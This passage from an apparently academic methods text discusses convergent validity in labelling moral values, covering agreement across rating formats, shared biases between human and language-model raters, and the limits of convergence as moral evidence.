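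Formats can also converge without distinguishing between values. If care ratings correlated at .42 with care comparisons and at .40 with fairness comparisons, both formats would be measuring something broader than care. The team could merge the two values into one label for concern about individuals, as Davidov and colleagues merged neighbouring values, or sharpen the definitions and collect new labels. Before merging, it should check whether care ratings also correlate at about .40 with authority comparisons. If they do, the formats might be picking up something that is not a value, such as how dramatic the text is. Asking a separate group of crowdworkers to rate how dramatic each text is would help settle that.

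Sometimes two methods agree and a third agrees with neither. Contreras's results fit this pattern if human ratings and language models' ratings count as two methods. The human and model ratings correlated at .51 on average, while self-reports correlated at only .09 with the human ratings and .13 with the models'. The practical lesson is to avoid using self-reports as evidence of behaviour, though the agreement between human and model raters is weaker evidence because they shared a format.

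If free text disagreed with the other two formats in the invented study, the team should check the question and the coding before dropping the format. It should then test the remaining two formats on new texts, because picking the pair that agrees best in one sample tends to exaggerate how well they agree. The team should also report the rejected format, so that readers know how many it tried.

A single value can fail in every format while the others succeed. If care and fairness converged but authority did not, the team would check whether authority was too rare and whether its definition covered several different things. It could keep using the care and fairness labels while it revised authority, because they don't depend on it.

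A result in which only one value succeeds needs more caution. Of Contreras's five traits, only verbosity showed much convergence between self-reports and human ratings, with a correlation of .40. If all five true correlations were zero and the models were independent, the highest would still reach .40 about 11% of the time. Verbosity is therefore a good candidate for a new study with more models, which is roughly how Contreras treats it.

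### Three objections to relying on convergence

Different formats may measure different things, rather than the same thing with different errors. A rating might record a reader's first reaction, while a written answer records what the reader can justify after some thought. Calling the difference "method variance" would then treat a real difference as measurement error. Contreras raises this possibility about his own results, suggesting that survey questions might bring out a "survey-taking" persona that does not appear in ordinary conversation. Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt statements about women trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

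A low correlation between formats cannot show whether ratings capture a first reaction or only reflect how people use a five-point scale, but further data can help. If ratings capture a first reaction, the part of them that other formats do not predict should predict something outside the study, such as whether new readers call the text moving after ten seconds. If that part only reflects how people use the scale, it should predict other five-point ratings and little else. If the first reaction is real, the formats measure two constructs, which should have different names. Both formats may then be valid, but a single "care" label would not mean the same thing in each.

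The objection is also stronger for ratings and rankings of people's own values, which measure strength and priority, than for Huang's three formats, which all concerned the same choice. When the questions are that closely matched, low agreement between formats would be harder to attribute to a difference in what they elicit.

A second worry is that all the methods share a bias, so that they agree for the wrong reason. Contreras found a possible case in responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to users and engages with them. Self-reports correlated at .53 with other language models' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings, although the human and model ratings correlated at .59. Suppose one trait explained all three correlations, with positive loadings $a$ for self-reports, $b$ for model ratings and $c$ for human ratings. Then

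$$r_{\text{self,human}} = ac \;\geq\; b^2ac = (ab)(bc) = r_{\text{self,model}} \times r_{\text{model,human}}$$

because $b^2$ cannot exceed 1. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings should therefore have been at least .53 × .59, or .31. The observed .18 suggests that self-reports and model ratings share something that human ratings lack, and controlling for the length and formatting of the outputs did not remove the link.

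The evidence for that shared component is weak. The 95% interval for the shortfall includes zero, and the difference between .53 and .18 was significant at .04 in a single test, without correction for the other traits. But the example shows how the mistake could happen. A researcher who compared self-reports only with language models' ratings would have seen a correlation of .53 and might have accepted the questionnaire as valid.

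Human raters made this possible bias visible. Adding more language models would probably have helped much less, because their errors are correlated. Even a study with very different methods cannot rule out a bias that all its methods share, and a bias that affects only one value can be especially hard to notice. If every invented format gave higher authority scores to texts that mention uniforms, the validity correlations for authority would rise and the rest of the matrix could look normal.

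The team could test that suspicion by putting a uniform on a character who has no power over anyone, such as a musician in a marching band, and seeing whether authority scores rise in all three formats. Such tests work only for biases that somebody has thought of. A claim of convergent validity should therefore name the methods whose results agreed, so that later researchers can try a method that might not have the same bias.

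The third objection is that convergence shows what a label measures, not whether a moral judgment is right. In one dilemma from Jung and colleagues' advice task, Julia's boss has deliberately left her colleagues out of an event. A model that advises Julia to keep quiet gets a higher score for authority. Several methods could agree that the advice favours authority, and it could still be bad advice. Sakhawat and colleagues use the term "stubborn misalignment" for answers that stay close together but far from the desired reference. Their framework measures that distance, but someone has to choose the reference, such as a human baseline or a safety policy, and the choice can be morally wrong.

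This objection matters little for value labels, which describe what a text expresses. A text can express respect for authority while praising a cruel punishment, and a high authority score is then correct. The objection matters more for verdicts, such as whether the nurse in the invented text acted wrongly, because readers can easily mistake agreement between methods for moral evidence. Such agreement can show that a verdict does not depend on how someone asked the question. But whether the nurse was right to let the boy in depends on reasons that a correlation does not measure, such as the boy's need to see his father and the purpose of the visiting rules.
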